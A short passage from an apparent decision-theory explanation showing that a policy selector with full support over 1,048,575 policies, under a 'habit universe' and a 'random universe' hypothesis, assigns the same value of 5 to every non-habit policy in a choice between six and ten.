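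Full support would give a policy selector a value for every policy, but the values would often be the same. Suppose the agent makes one of 20 possible observations before it chooses between the six and the ten, and its only hypotheses are again the habit universe and the random universe. The habit universe allows only the policy "always six". Each of the other 1,048,575 policies has a probability of about one in 105 million, all of it from the random universe. Conditioning on any of them gives a value of 5, whether the policy takes the ten after only one of the 20 observations or after all of them.
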